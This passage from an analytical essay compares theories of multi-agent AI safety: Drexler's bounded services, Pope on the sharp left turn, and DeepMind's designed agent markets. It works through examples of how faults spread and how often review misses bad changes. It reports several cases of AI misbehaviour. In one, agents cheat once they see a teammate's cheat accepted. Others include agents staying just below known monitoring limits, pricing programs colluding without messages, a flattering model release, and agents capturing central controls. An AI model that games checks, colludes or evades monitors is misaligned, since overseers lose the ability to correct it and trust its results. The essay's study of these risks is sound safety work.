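In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), whom Boudry quoted on selection in machine learning, criticises the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. He looks instead at the services that AI systems provide. *AI Services (CAIS)* describes a service as delivering a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. This includes translation, even at a superhuman level, but excludes making a company as rich as possible for ever.

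Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, gives the fullest version of the argument. Its first premise is that developers select models for doing tasks well, whereas evolution selected animals for survival, so a capable model need not have any drive to preserve itself. The second is that large projects can be divided into bounded tasks. The Moon landings succeeded because separate teams planned, decided, built and checked, although nobody involved understood the whole project. The third is that some AI systems can propose plans while others criticise them, and these opposing roles make it hard for them to conspire. Drexler concludes that people can use superhuman abilities safely if the overall system is well structured, even when they can't trust every component.

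Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied to Drexler that splitting a system into services may lose what is essential to intelligence. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report seemed to assume developers would train a separate model for each task, whereas they now train one general model and adapt it to thousands of tasks. Services that look independent may therefore share a model and its flaws. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* adds that Drexler says little about when people would still want agents. For example, an investor who simply wants more money may prefer to give one agent an open-ended instruction.

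The bank's tuner fits Drexler's description fairly closely and still goes wrong. Each revision of a prompt is a bounded task, and no component has the goal of surviving or refusing claims. But the bank repeats the task every two hours and keeps whatever scores best, so the bounded tasks form an unbounded process. Drexler could reasonably answer that the bank left out part of the structure, namely rival critics whose job is to find out why disputes close so quickly. Safety would then depend on what the critics look for and whether the bank pays attention to them.

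### What animals forget

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to one popular use of evolution as a precedent for AI. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and people then developed science and industry in a tiny fraction of that time. Some theorists expect a similar leap in AI, called a "sharp left turn", in which training produces something inside a model that gains abilities much faster than training itself could add them.

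Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the leap in human capabilities to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, so what they learned is lost when they die. Culture let humans keep that knowledge and build on it. Developers already save what an AI model learns in training, so Pope concludes that AI has no comparable store of lost learning to recover, and that the human leap is no reason to expect one in AI. Pope argues that recreating the human leap would require developers to build a second learning process inside the first, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

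*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the premise about animals. Many species teach their young, pass on useful microbes, or leave behind structures such as beaver dams. If so many species had already found ways around the bottleneck, it would be surprising if humans could still gain so much by doing the same. This objection weakens Pope's explanation of human history more than it weakens the contrast with AI training, in which a developer keeps everything the model has learned.

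However, Pope is discussing the training of a single model. In an AI tool ecosystem, an agent loses what it has worked out when a conversation ends, unless something saves it. Operators are now removing this bottleneck by giving agents notes, memories and shared files. The human precedent is more relevant here than in training, and it suggests agents could accumulate methods quickly once they can pass them on. Their situation still differs greatly from the human one, because operators choose which files to keep and can read or delete them.

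### Markets that people design for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, take a position between these two in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They consider how people should arrange markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such a market can arise by accident or by design, and the more permeable it is, the more events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. They expect an accidental and very permeable market by default, where something like the Flash Crash could spill over into people's lives. No company can prevent this alone, because permeability depends on what everyone does.

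Designed rules could also help agents share scarce resources. In one of their examples, two personal assistants bid for the same holiday accommodation on the same date. The one that gives way receives virtual money, which it can spend on a request its user cares about more. The researchers who shared a computing budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments had no such rule for ranking their jobs. Bidding might have provided one, though it would not help with agents that never act, since they would not bid either.

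The same group's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. The first AGI might be a patchwork of narrower agents that pass work to one another. The argument for easier correction is that these agents interact through channels that people can design and record, and that people can regulate those channels without understanding what goes on inside each agent. A patchwork may therefore be easier to govern than one opaque machine, but only if somebody builds the institutions to do it. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of institutions: rules for the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

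Under the more specific proposals, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a fee based on how much it repeats existing text, since clutter makes searching harder for everyone else. If agents began to trade unusually fast, software would first raise the cost of each transaction, and would pause the whole market only if this failed. Agents with important jobs would deposit money and lose it if they negligently caused harm. The group wants these measures for large networks that do not exist yet, and says that many of the measures still need development. It also assumes that the layers fail mostly independently. The correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues measured are a reason to doubt this wherever two layers rely on similar models.

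The five arguments use the three differences in different ways:

| Argument | Speed | Exact copying | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Companies that wait for people fall behind | Plays little part | Software can replace managers and engineers |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Culture changes before people can develop defences | AI workers are cheap to multiply | AI can replace human judgement |
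| Drexler | Feedback leads to quick revisions | A frozen model stays the same while it works | Models propose plans and criticise them |
| Pope | Plays little part | Training keeps what the model learns | Plays little part |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Automatic limits have to act before people can | Copies of one model may work together more easily | Agents can bargain and delegate tasks |

### Where the theorists disagree

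Drexler and Pope assume a developer who chooses the task and can change it, while Critch assumes a market in which nobody does. This difference also explains why Boudry and Friederich's domestication reply convinces some readers and not others. The bank is in both situations, because it decides how its tuner scores prompts while customers decide which banks grow. One test of who controls the selection criterion is how long the bank could use a slower, fairer score before lost business forced it to go back. The bank is in control if it could do so for years, but if it could last only a month, competition is in control, whatever the bank's managers would prefer.

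Whether competition removes safeguards depends partly on whether they slow a company's growth by a set amount per cycle or per year. A critic of Critch argued that looking after people would take such a small share of a rich economy that careful companies could easily keep up. Critch agreed about the long run but expected careless companies to have a larger advantage early on. Suppose a safeguard applied in every cycle, such as a human signature on each revision, reduces careful companies' business relative to that of careless ones by 1 percent per cycle. The ratio between them halves in 69 cycles, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. That takes 69 years if a cycle lasts a year, but less than six days if it lasts two hours. If the safeguard's effect on growth is instead fixed per year, as with a monthly audit, shorter cycles make no difference.

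Tomašev and colleagues share Critch's worry that safer agents will lose customers because they are slower and more expensive, but they think rules can correct this. Suppose safety checks add 8 percent to an agent's price, and buyers will pay only 5 percent more for a certified agent. Careful suppliers would still lose sales, but a 3 percent charge on uncertified agents would close the gap. Setting that charge requires knowing these figures, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that costs and risks are hard to estimate in advance for complex tasks. Critch also doesn't think safer agents will inevitably lose out, and cites policy research on industries where competition raised standards. The slow adoption of agents gives governments some time to introduce such charges before most companies depend on them.

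The theorists also fear different things, and a loss of human influence is easy to confuse with emergent agency. Critch declines to call a robust process an agent, because the label would cause more confusion than it is worth. By the test used for the bank, competition in the stories looks like an agent, since it reaches the same outcome by a different route in each version. But people lose control whether or not competition counts as an agent, and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on the system as a whole having a goal.

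Loss of influence needs a separate test, which checks whether a system responds when people want something else, not whether it finds a way around an obstacle. If nobody at the bank reads complaints any more, refusals continue whatever customers want, and customers have lost their influence over a system that may have no goal. Conversely, a team of agents might get around every obstacle and still stop as soon as its owner tells it to. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring, for example, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. When groups of agents cannot even share a budget, that is evidence against emergent agency, but it does little to show that people whose jobs or benefits depend on those agents can influence them.

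### Speed with copying

A network that copies quickly and exactly can spread a repair as fast as a fault, but the fault usually has a head start. Suppose a bad instruction passes from agent to agent and reaches twice as many every hour. After ten hours, 1,024 agents have it, and somebody releases a repair that spreads in the same way from a single agent. After ten more hours, 1,024 agents have the repair and about a million have met the fault. As long as both still have new agents to reach,

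agents reached by the fault / agents reached by the repair = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If copying becomes twice as fast and people still need ten hours to respond, the ratio rises from about a thousand to about a million, so faster copying spreads the fault more than it speeds up the repair.

The result is quite different if one party can send the repair to every agent at once. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot reach every copy. Whoever sends the repair must also know that it is needed. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when identical agents fail together, they all give the same confident answer and none reports a problem, so the failure looks like successful checking. This lengthens the delay in the formula.

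A central channel that reaches every copy at once can spread a fault as well as correct one. OpenAI used such a channel both to release the flattering version of GPT-4o and to withdraw it. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture the central controls and turn them off or misuse them. An operator can limit the spread of faults by releasing ordinary updates in stages and changing every copy at once only to restore versions that have already worked. Limiting the risk of capture requires someone independent of the operator to monitor it.

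### Copying with reasoning

Copies that reason alike can often predict one another. Two copies that have to choose a meeting place without talking will probably choose the same one. Shulman's superorganisms are the extreme case of this kind of coordination. It could help a team, but it could also help agents that ought to be competing. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging messages. Sellers that all used copies of one model might do this more easily.

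Drexler replies that deliberate differences between AI systems can make it almost certain that they will fail to cooperate against people. Models from different companies do share many errors, but this does not refute him, because models can make the same errors without sharing a plan.

People can learn about all the copies by testing one, but only if the test resembles real use, including what the copies will see of each other's work. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so a bank that tested its agents one at a time could badly underestimate cheating. Agents that can reason may also recognise a fixed limit and stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from them. Copying and reasoning together therefore make correction easier when people test whole groups under realistic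 conditions, but otherwise mostly help the agents act together.

Rivals are a harder case, because each controls its own agents. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says the crux is whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Skilled AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might invent more elaborate threats. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes one obstacle. Before trusting another country's AI to keep a promise, a country would want its own AI to inspect that AI's code and training data, but the other country would refuse for fear that the inspector was a spy. Exact copying might help a little if both sides could examine one model and then each run a copy of it, but each would still have to check which instructions the other had given its copy.

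### Speed with reasoning

Fast models that can reason find improvements sooner, and other fast models can review what they find. Review keeps up only if it misses a smaller share of bad changes as the number of changes grows:

bad changes released per day = changes per day × share that are bad × share of bad changes that review misses

Suppose the bank's tuner writes 12 revisions a day, 1 percent of them are harmful, and the reviewer misses 5 percent of the harmful ones. About one harmful revision gets through every 167 days. If the tuner speeds up to 1,200 revisions a day and nothing else changes, one gets through about every 40 hours. To return to the old rate, the reviewer would have to miss only 0.05 percent of the harmful revisions. A faster reviewer of the same quality could read all 1,200 revisions but would still miss 5 percent of the harmful ones. This calculation also underestimates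 how many get through, because the tuner will adapt to the review as it would to any other check.

For some work, checking is so much more reliable than searching that speed favours correction. Drexler expects AI to write more and more programs together with mathematical proofs that they meet their specifications. A simple checker can reject false proofs, however many programs the AI tries. This helps correction only if people can state what they want precisely enough to be checked. The bank can ask for a proof that its software never pays the same claim twice. But the checker would also accept a valid proof that the software closes, by evening, every dispute that lacks a transaction number, because it checks only whether the program meets its specification.
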